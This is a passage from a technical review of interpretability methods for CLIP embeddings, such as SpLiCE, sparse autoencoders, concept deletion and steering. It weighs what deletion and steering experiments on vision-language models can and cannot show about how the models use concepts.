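Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, address non-identifiability more directly. They add an assumption to the training, called Iso-Energy, that a concept shared by images and text has the same energy in both:

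E_image[zₖ²] = E_text[zₖ²]

Energy here is the average squared activation, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues used the plain average. To apply the assumption, Dhimoïla and colleagues add a small reward for similarity between the codes of a picture and its caption. This is stricter than requiring equal energy. A latent that responded to dogs in pictures and cars in captions could have equal energy in both, but it wouldn't make the codes of matching pictures and captions more similar.

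Dhimoïla and colleagues' aligned autoencoder picks atoms one at a time, as matching pursuit does. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) had already reported that this kind of encoder finds more shared concepts than standard ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the reward on artificial data, where they knew the true atoms. When the shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the reward raised the accuracy of matching learned latents to true ones from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward, so the reward didn't seem to produce false shared concepts.

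They then trained both versions on six vision-language models. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the aligned dictionary explained slightly less of the variance than the ordinary one, 83.7% compared with 85.9%. Their explanations of how CLIP connects pictures and captions differed much more. In the ordinary dictionary, latents that respond to both modalities accounted for about a third as much of the alignment as single-modality latents did. In the aligned dictionary, they accounted for more than four times as much. This ratio also rose for the other five models, but only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

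Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared atoms carry the information common to images and text, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues emphasized pairs of single-modality atoms. The two CLIP dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, so reconstruction quality can't show which account is right. The results on artificial data support the aligned dictionary if Iso-Energy holds for CLIP, but the test didn't establish that it does. The finding that most concepts belong to one modality therefore results at least partly from how researchers train the autoencoder.

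### Whether human concepts lie inside a learned cone

A stable dictionary might still lack the concepts people care about. Rocchi and colleagues test this by comparing an autoencoder with a concept bottleneck model trained on the same network. The bottleneck model has a direction for each labeled concept, such as a bird's wing color. They check whether each labeled direction lies in the autoencoder's concept cone, which is the set of all combinations of the autoencoder's atoms with nonnegative weights.

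They use three main measures:

- Coverage is the share of the labeled directions' squared length that the cone can reproduce. For each direction vᵢ, a solver finds a sparse nonnegative sum of atoms, v̂ᵢ, and coverage is Σ‖v̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖².
- Alignment compares individual atoms with individual labeled concepts. It averages two correlations, one between their directions and one between their activations across images, taking the closest matches for each atom.
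- Predictability (R²) is how much of the variation in the labeled concept scores a linear formula can predict from all the autoencoder's activations together.

A direction can be inside the cone without matching any atom. For example, (1, 0) is the sum of equal multiples of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Similarly, a linear formula may predict "red wing" perfectly from a hundred latents, none of which represents red wings.

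As a control, Rocchi and colleagues repeated the measurements with untrained autoencoders that had random weights. These were the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Alignment, trained | Alignment, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
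| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The random dictionaries had far higher coverage despite being untrained. Their atoms point in all directions, so nonnegative sums of them can reach almost anywhere. The ViT autoencoder had 1,536 atoms in 768 dimensions. With exactly twice as many random directions as dimensions, there is a 50% chance that the directions surround the origin, which makes their cone the entire space. Training moves the atoms toward the region where embeddings lie, which narrows the cone.

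Low coverage doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong either, because a direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that the concept adds to an embedding. Suppose an autoencoder has correctly learned "husky" as (1, 0) and "wolf" as (0.8, 0.6). A bottleneck model that must detect huskies and ignore wolves could use the direction (0.6, −0.8), which has a dot product of 0.6 with "husky" and zero with "wolf". The closest vector in the cone is (0.6, 0), so coverage is only 0.36 even though both concepts are in the dictionary.

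Coverage also depends heavily on dictionary size. For ViT on ImageNet, increasing the number of latents from 3,072 to 6,144 raised coverage from 0.04 to 0.76, but raised R² only from 0.80 to 0.83. Coverage can thus change greatly when the latents' predictive power changes little, which is another reason not to use it alone.

R² separates trained from random autoencoders well on ImageNet but less well on the CUB bird pictures. On CUB with ViT, R² was 0.81 for the trained autoencoder and 0.71 for the random one, and the alignment scores were equal at 0.09. As with classifiers built on random words, a linear formula can recover much of the embedding from random latents. On ImageNet with ViT, R² varied by only about 0.001 across three seeds, but this is weak evidence that each run learns the same atoms, because different atoms that cover the same region could predict the concepts equally well.

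The reference concepts also have limits. Human annotators provided the 168 attributes for CUB, but a vision-language model labeled the 3,545 concepts for ImageNet. Rocchi and colleagues treat agreement with a bottleneck model as only a partial check of whether a dictionary is correct.

The study is only indirect evidence about CLIP word lists. It used ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2 models, which have no text encoder matched to their image embeddings, and its reference directions were classifier weights trained on labeled images, not text embeddings. A CLIP autoencoder could do well on the bottleneck test and still have atoms that match few words.

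## Whether named directions are causally used

Bhalla and colleagues found the concept "desert" more often in CIFAR-100's camel images than in its kangaroo images, and they warn that classifiers may use it as a shortcut. The concept weights show only that camels and deserts appear together. Testing whether a classifier relies on "desert" requires deleting that concept and checking whether the predictions change.

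An experiment of this kind can support three different claims:

- "Desert" helps rebuild the embedding, so the reconstruction gets worse without it.
- Deleting "desert" from the code changes a classifier that takes the code as its input.
- Deleting "desert" from the original embedding changes what existing software does with that embedding.

Only the last claim is about CLIP as people normally use it, because image search and zero-shot classification use the whole embedding, including the part the dictionary doesn't capture.

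A classifier built on the code causally uses the named directions by construction. Suppose it computes a class score as Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ is atom j's weight in the image's code and vⱼ is the importance the classifier has learned for that atom. Deleting atom j changes the score by exactly vⱼwⱼ, which can be calculated without running the experiment. Bhalla and colleagues note that setting wⱼ to zero and setting vⱼ to zero are equivalent edits. Deleting an atom can still test its name, by showing whether the images whose scores change are the ones a reader would expect.

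### What deleting an atom does to a score

For a zero-shot classifier, simple algebra gives the effect of a deletion. Write the embedding as its atoms plus the residual r, and take the dot product with a class sentence t:

⟨z, t⟩ = Σⱼ wⱼ⟨cⱼ, t⟩ + ⟨r, t⟩

Deleting atom j lowers the score by wⱼ⟨cⱼ, t⟩, if we ignore the rescaling of the embedding to length 1. Suppose a picture's code has "duck" at 0.5 and "lake" at 0.3. Their cosines with the sentence "a photo of a duck" are 0.6 and 0.1, and the residual contributes 0.15, so the score is 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.48. Deleting "duck" lowers the full embedding's score from 0.48 to 0.18. The reconstruction leaves out the residual, so its score falls by the same 0.30, from 0.33 to 0.03.

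This difference can decide the prediction. Suppose the sentence "a photo of a boat" gets 0.10 from "lake", nothing from "duck" and 0.02 from the residual:

| Class sentence | Reconstruction | Same, without "duck" | Full embedding | Same, without "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a duck" | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| "a photo of a boat" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The same deletion changes the prediction from duck to boat for the reconstruction but not for the original embedding. Dropping the residual would therefore make the prediction seem to depend on "duck" alone, when the residual also carries enough information to recognize the bird. If the residual favored the boat instead, dropping it could make the deletion look less important than it is.

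Rescaling the whole embedding after an edit divides every class score by the same length, so it can't change which class scores highest. SpLiCE's reconstruction is different because it scales the weighted sum of words to length 1 before adding the average image embedding. If "duck" and "lake" are at right angles, this step turns their weights of 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.86 and 0.51. If "duck" is removed and the edited code goes through the same step, the weight of "lake" becomes 1, nearly double its 0.51 before the edit.

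The effect also depends on how the dictionary divides up a concept. Suppose the code has "duck" at 0.25 and "mallard" at 0.25, and both words have a cosine of 0.6 with the class sentence. The embedding and the score are the same as before, but deleting "duck" now removes only 0.15, so "duck" seems half as important. Because the measured effect is specific to an atom in a particular code, two dictionaries that fit an embedding equally well can lead to different conclusions about what matters.

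A good experiment would keep the residual, delete related atoms together, and compare the effect with that of deleting other active atoms of similar weight. Deleting random directions is a weaker test, because in 512 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with a class sentence. Deleting one at a weight of 0.5 would therefore change the score by only 0.02.

### Deleting glasses and forests from SpLiCE codes

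Bhalla and colleagues edited SpLiCE codes of faces from CelebA by setting all weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. They then measured how well two kinds of classifier could tell whether a person was wearing glasses, and whether the person was a man or a woman. One kind compared the rebuilt embedding with class sentences, and the other was a linear classifier trained on the codes.

| Classifier | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
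|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE reconstruction | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Same, after the deletion | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear classifier on SpLiCE codes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Same, after the deletion | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The zero-shot result is more informative because nobody trained that classifier on the codes. Deleting the glasses words lowered its score by 19 points on glasses and only one on gender, so the words carry roughly the information their names suggest. The linear classifier lost four points on gender, so the edit was less precise for that classifier.

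Neither edit removed everything. If the test had equal numbers of people with and without glasses, guessing would give 0.50, and an accuracy of 0.69 would mean that other words still helped, plausibly ones such as "sunglasses" or "reading". The gender score is a useful check for side effects, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't delete other words with similar weights for comparison. They also left out the residual, so the experiment can't rule out that the original embedding would have classified glasses well even without these two words.

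They made a similar edit on Waterbirds, where most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so a classifier can do well on the training pictures by using the background. SpLiCE's codes show this correlation. In the training set, the average weight on "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the more balanced test set, the weights were 0.010 and 0.008.

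Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". A linear classifier's accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while its accuracy on landbirds against land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. Deleting a group of related words was a better design than deleting one, but the classifier still got 40% of these waterbirds wrong. Some of those errors may come from land words they didn't delete. They report no results for birds against water, where an edit that makes "waterbird" a more likely answer could cause errors.

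### Waterbirds with learned directions

Rao and colleagues used a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which every training picture has a background that matches the bird. The classifier they edited used five latents per class. The landbird latents included "sparrow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird latents were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They counted five of the ten as bird latents, based on the names.

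| Accuracy (%) | All latents | Only bird latents | No bird latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Overall | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |

The opposite edit, removing the bird latents, was a sensible control. If any deletion helped by simplifying the classifier, this one should have helped too. Instead, accuracy on the two mismatched groups fell to less than 30%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining latents evidently followed the background, as most of their names suggest. This is good evidence for the names as a group, though not for "clic".

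The Waterbirds experiment still tests a new classifier that takes only ten latent activations as input. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) argue in *From What to How* that a classifier trained on an autoencoder's activations can no longer explain the original CLIP model. This seems right, because the Waterbirds result shows how to repair Rao and colleagues' classifier, but a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP embeddings could rely on different directions. Rao and colleagues could also easily have compared their choice of latents with random choices, since there are only 252 ways to keep five latents out of ten.

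Zhao and colleagues came closer to how CLIP is normally used by testing zero-shot classification with the sentences "a landbird" and "a waterbird". They split Waterbirds embeddings into 50 perpendicular directions with their rotation method, Varimax. To remove background directions, they matched each direction with descriptions such as "A {bird} with a {background} background" and deleted it if the best matches shared a background but named different birds.

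Accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 38.1% to 60.7% after the deletion. Zhao and colleagues also tested the reconstruction with all 50 directions, which gave 39.0%, so compressing the embedding accounts for 0.9 points of the gain and the deletion for the other 21.7. Because the directions are perpendicular, no near-duplicate of a deleted direction can remain, although a background may be spread over several directions.

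The other two datasets provide much weaker support. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the unwanted concept was eyeglasses, deleting eyeglasses raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 75.1%. Average accuracy rose more, from 78.1% to 82.6%, so the gap between the two widened. On iWildCam, which has 182 animal classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% with the original embedding to 18.8% after the deletion. But the average accuracy per class was only 0.6%, and a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture would score 1/182, or 0.5%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from choosing a common class more often.

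### When one deleted word changes the similarity of two videos

Peirone and colleagues took pairs of similar videos, deleted one word from a code, scaled up the remaining weights and measured the similarity again. The similarity dropped significantly with SpLiCE, although the videos still had the same subject, location and objects, but hardly changed with their own method, GRACE. They conclude that SpLiCE concentrates too much weight on a few words.

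The conclusion about concentration is reasonable, but the test provides little evidence about what CLIP uses. Suppose two videos have identical codes whose weights add up to 1, and we measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences between weights. If we delete a word of weight w from one code and rescale the rest, the distance is always 2w, whatever the word means. A word with weight 0.6 gives a distance of 1.2, and a word with weight 0.1 gives 0.2. GRACE spreads its weight over more words, so it would pass this test even if the words were wrong.

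A small change after a deletion can also mean that related words still carry the deleted information. In another experiment by Peirone and colleagues, linear classifiers predicted the type of activity in a video, such as cooking, from the codes. With SpLiCE's codes, the classifiers used about 633 words on average, compared with 28 for GRACE, and were more accurate (a mean average precision of 86% against 73%). If information about cooking is spread over hundreds of words, deleting two or three should leave most of it in place.

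The table compares the edits described so far.

| Edit | What reads the edited result | Comparison included |
|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE, glasses | class sentences, or a classifier trained on codes | accuracy on gender |
| SpLiCE, land backgrounds | classifier trained on codes | landbirds on land |
| Discover-then-Name, backgrounds | classifier trained on codes | the opposite deletion |
| Varimax, backgrounds | class sentences | reconstruction without deletion |
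| GRACE's test of SpLiCE | similarity of two videos | the same edit to GRACE |

All of these experiments left out the residual, and none compared the deletion with deletions of other atoms of similar weight. The edits scored with class sentences come closest to supporting a claim about CLIP, because they change only the embedding and keep the usual classifier. But they still show how the classifier responds to a rebuilt embedding, which differs from CLIP's original. The difference is large for SpLiCE, whose short codes change many of CLIP's predictions even before any edit.

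### Random words in class descriptions

The edits also lack a control in which the words have the wrong meaning. Research on class descriptions suggests that such a control matters. A popular way to improve zero-shot classification is to compare the image with class descriptions written by a language model, such as "a duck, which has webbed feet". Higher accuracy with these descriptions doesn't by itself show that CLIP used webbed feet to recognize ducks.

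In *Waffling Around for Performance* (2023), Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced meaningful descriptions with random words and random strings of characters, and accuracy was about as good. Rao and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that explanations from concept bottleneck models are faithful.

The result makes sense because every sentence still contains the class name. Suppose the embedding of "a duck, which has X" is roughly p + u, where p comes from "duck" and u comes from X. Averaged over several descriptions, the score of an image with embedding z is ⟨z, p⟩ plus the average of ⟨z, u⟩. If every class gets the same random words, the second term is the same for all classes and doesn't affect which one scores highest. Using several sentences may still help by reducing the effect of any one wording.

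Figures in Rao and colleagues' comparison also suggest that meaningful descriptions add little accuracy. DCLIP, which classifies images using descriptions from a language model, reached 59.6% on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the same as ordinary zero-shot classification. With ViT-B/16, DCLIP reached 68.0%, compared with 68.6% for zero-shot classification. The zero-shot figures come from the original CLIP paper and may use different prompts, so small differences mean little.

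Later tests by Dreyer and colleagues provide somewhat more support for descriptions. They measured how well CLIP separates true images of a class from misleading ones, and found that richer prompts, made with sentence templates and detailed descriptions, improved the separation. The gains were largest for pictures containing misleading text. But a template such as "an image of", which contains no information about the class, also helped with those pictures. Templates helped less with ambiguous names like "crane", where one would expect a real description to be more useful.

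This suggests that in SpLiCE, too, a sensible word can accompany a correct prediction without the word's meaning having caused the prediction. The parallel is incomplete because Roth and colleagues changed the class sentences and left the image embeddings alone. SpLiCE's vocabulary did beat random directions on zero-shot accuracy, but random directions differ from irrelevant words, whose embeddings lie in the same region as other text embeddings. A vocabulary of real words unrelated to the images would be a closer match to what Roth and colleagues did.

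### Tracing CLIP's own scores to latents

Dreyer and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders instead of building a new classifier. The autoencoders have 30,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and take as input the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces after its last block. Only a normalization step and a linear map separate this vector from the final embedding. The researchers write the vector as the sum of the active atoms, a constant and the autoencoder's error. Setting a latent to zero leaves the error unchanged.

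For each picture and class sentence, they define a latent's relevance as the drop in the cosine score y when its activation aⱼ becomes zero. Computing this for thousands of latents one by one would be slow, so they estimate it from the slope of the score:

Rⱼ = y − y(aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

If we leave out the normalization step and use atoms and embeddings of length 1, the estimate becomes

wⱼ (⟨cⱼ, t⟩ − y⟨cⱼ, z⟩)

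The part before the minus sign is the effect from the duck example, and the part after it corrects for rescaling. An atom that points in a similar direction to the embedding contributes less, because removing it also shortens the embedding. The slope gives a good estimate for small activations but not for large ones. Suppose "duck" has a weight of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.55 with the picture's embedding. The estimated drop is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.48 × 0.55), or 0.17, while the exact drop after rescaling is 0.26. At a weight of 0.05, the estimate is 0.017 and the exact drop is 0.018.

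Dreyer and colleagues therefore checked the estimates by deleting latents from real embeddings. They used 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes and deleted the latents in order of estimated relevance, highest first. In a second test, they began with every latent at zero and restored them in the same order. Compared with five other rankings, including a random ordering of the active latents, their ranking made the score fall fastest in the first test and recover fastest in the second.

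One of the weaker rankings, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. It ranks latents by the cosine between each atom and the class sentence, which is essentially how Discover-then-Name chooses a name. It ignores how active a latent is in the picture and how it overlaps with the others. Multiplying the cosine by the activation better predicted the effects of deletion, but the full estimate was still more accurate. A latent whose name fits a class can therefore have little effect on a particular prediction of that class.

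Dreyer and colleagues also looked for latents with high relevance but a poor match to the expected labels, and found some for "clipart", "game rendering" and "US states". Many latents were hard to interpret. Of the 17,455 with enough activations to study, most were strongly activated by images that didn't look much alike. But the correlation between a latent's activation strength and the similarity of those images was 0.75, so latents that activate more strongly tend to be easier to interpret.

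To find mistakes, researchers measured each latent's average relevance to a class on training images of that class. They then searched for images from outside the class that scored highly for it and in which some latent's relevance was more than three standard deviations above its average. They inspected these images by hand and found over 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, or from compound names like "Egyptian cat". Others came from text in the image or from things that often appear with the class.

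These failures show how a correct name can lead to a wrong explanation. A latent for construction cranes may respond only to construction cranes and still raise the score for the bird, because the text encoder gives the word "crane" one embedding for both meanings. The latent's name correctly identifies what is in the picture but doesn't explain why the bird's score rose.

### The same direction can matter to one system and not another

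Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP's class sentences with linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. The sentences were less affected by misleading objects and backgrounds, while the trained classifiers were much less affected by ambiguous words and by writing in the picture. Both methods used the same embeddings, so whether CLIP "uses" a direction depends on the method applied to the embedding.

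In their most convincing case, they trained a linear classifier to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. Two of the latents that most influenced the "not melanoma" score responded to red or pink coloring in the background. On average, they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output.

Dreyer and colleagues also changed the photographs themselves. When they added red, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, so the classifier missed about twice as many, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This test is stronger than any deletion from a code because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder being right. It also keeps the whole embedding. However, recoloring a photograph may change many latents at once, so the result is better evidence that the classifier uses redness than that it uses the individual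 latent.

A second classifier was then trained on embeddings with random amounts of the red direction added, so that red would not be a reliable clue. Adding red lowered its melanoma accuracy by only 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the first classifier. This links the problem fairly closely to the learned direction, though training with noise along an unrelated direction would have been a useful comparison.

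The system that uses the embedding can also be an image generator. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Daujotas that used autoencoder features from CLIP's image encoder to modify the images that diffusion models generate. If someone increases a latent named "snow" and snow appears, anyone can see that the name was right. This kind of test also avoids class sentences, so the text encoder can't favor one vocabulary over another. But it only shows how the generator responds to a direction, and a classifier may ignore the same direction.

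### Steering latents inside the image encoder

Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and changed latents while the encoder was processing an image, so that later layers worked with the altered values. To measure the effect, they compared the final embedding with about 5,000 words and converted the similarities into a probability distribution. A latent's steerability is the sum of the squared changes in these probabilities, averaged over images. If changing a latent moves all the probability to one new word, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

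Of 12,000 latents in layer 11, 1,322 passed the threshold of 0.1, and about 100 could move all the probability to a single word. One of the strongest raised the probability of "dragon" and little else. The rest had almost no effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Steering a quarter of the latents reached about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with 1% for a quarter of the layer's neurons.

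Roughly one latent in nine had a clear effect that a few words could describe. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the other latents may not affect CLIP's output in any meaningful way, may work only in combination with other latents, or may have effects that no word in the vocabulary describes. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related. A latent that raised "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5, well above the threshold.

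These experiments set latents to very high values, up to 150, above which nothing more changed. This shows what a direction can do when forced, but such values may never occur with a real picture. Suppression tests more directly whether a direction is used, because it removes something the encoder produced by itself. Joseph and colleagues report that suppressing chosen latents improved results on CelebA and Waterbirds and gave the best defense yet against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to make CLIP classify it as a tiger.

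According to Joseph and colleagues, PatchSAE, by Lim and colleagues, attributes concepts to particular parts of the picture. This would let a reader check whether a "duck" latent responds to the duck or to the lake around it. But a latent can respond to the right part of the picture without affecting the prediction, and Dreyer and colleagues count PatchSAE among the methods that explain what latents encode but not how they influence specific predictions.

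### Why the final embedding can't show how CLIP computed it

SpLiCE, Discover-then-Name and the other methods that decompose the final embedding start after the encoder has finished. Their codes depend only on the embedding, so two pictures with the same embedding get the same code, even if the earlier layers computed it differently.

For example, suppose a middle layer has one direction for the letters "tiger" and another for striped fur, and a later layer adds them to produce a "tiger" direction in the final embedding. A photograph of a tiger gives (0, 1) in the middle layer, and a photograph of a dog with "tiger" written on it gives (1, 0), so both score 1 on the final "tiger" direction. Deleting that direction from the final embedding removes "tiger" from both pictures, while suppressing the letters direction in the middle layer removes it only from the picture of the dog.

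Real embeddings probably keep some trace of the difference, but Joseph and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They found that suppression separated wanted from unwanted concepts best in the middle layers. The vector that becomes the final embedding also goes from a few active latents to many around layers 6 and 7. Before that point it may contain too little to edit, and by the end the encoder may have mixed concepts that were still separate in the middle layers.

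SpLiCE has the same difficulty with ordinary photographs. For one picture, the code included the words on a sign, and Bhalla and colleagues concluded that CLIP prioritizes text over objects. The code shows that the words reached the embedding. But a word like "coffee" could come from the sign, from a cup on the table or from the look of the café, and its weight would be the same in each case. Identifying the source would require covering the sign or changing the layers that process it.
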